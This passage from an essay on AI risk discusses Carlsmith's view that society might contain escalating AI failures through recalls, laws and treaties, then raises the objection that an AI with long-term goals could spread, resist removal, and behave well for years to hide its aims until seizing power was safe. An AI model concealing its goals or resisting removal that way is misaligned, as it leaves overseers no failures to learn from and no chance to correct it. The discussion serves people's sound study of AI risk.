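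Carlsmith gives some support to this approach. He thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious AI failures and respond to each with product recalls, new laws or international agreements. People have held back from technologies before. Accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

The strongest objection is that resilience works best against harm that people can see and survive. Carlsmith notes that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to stop anyone from removing it. An AI with long-term goals might do both. It might also behave well for years after its release because trying to gain power would be too risky while people could still stop it. During those years, the people responsible for society's defences would have no failures to learn from.
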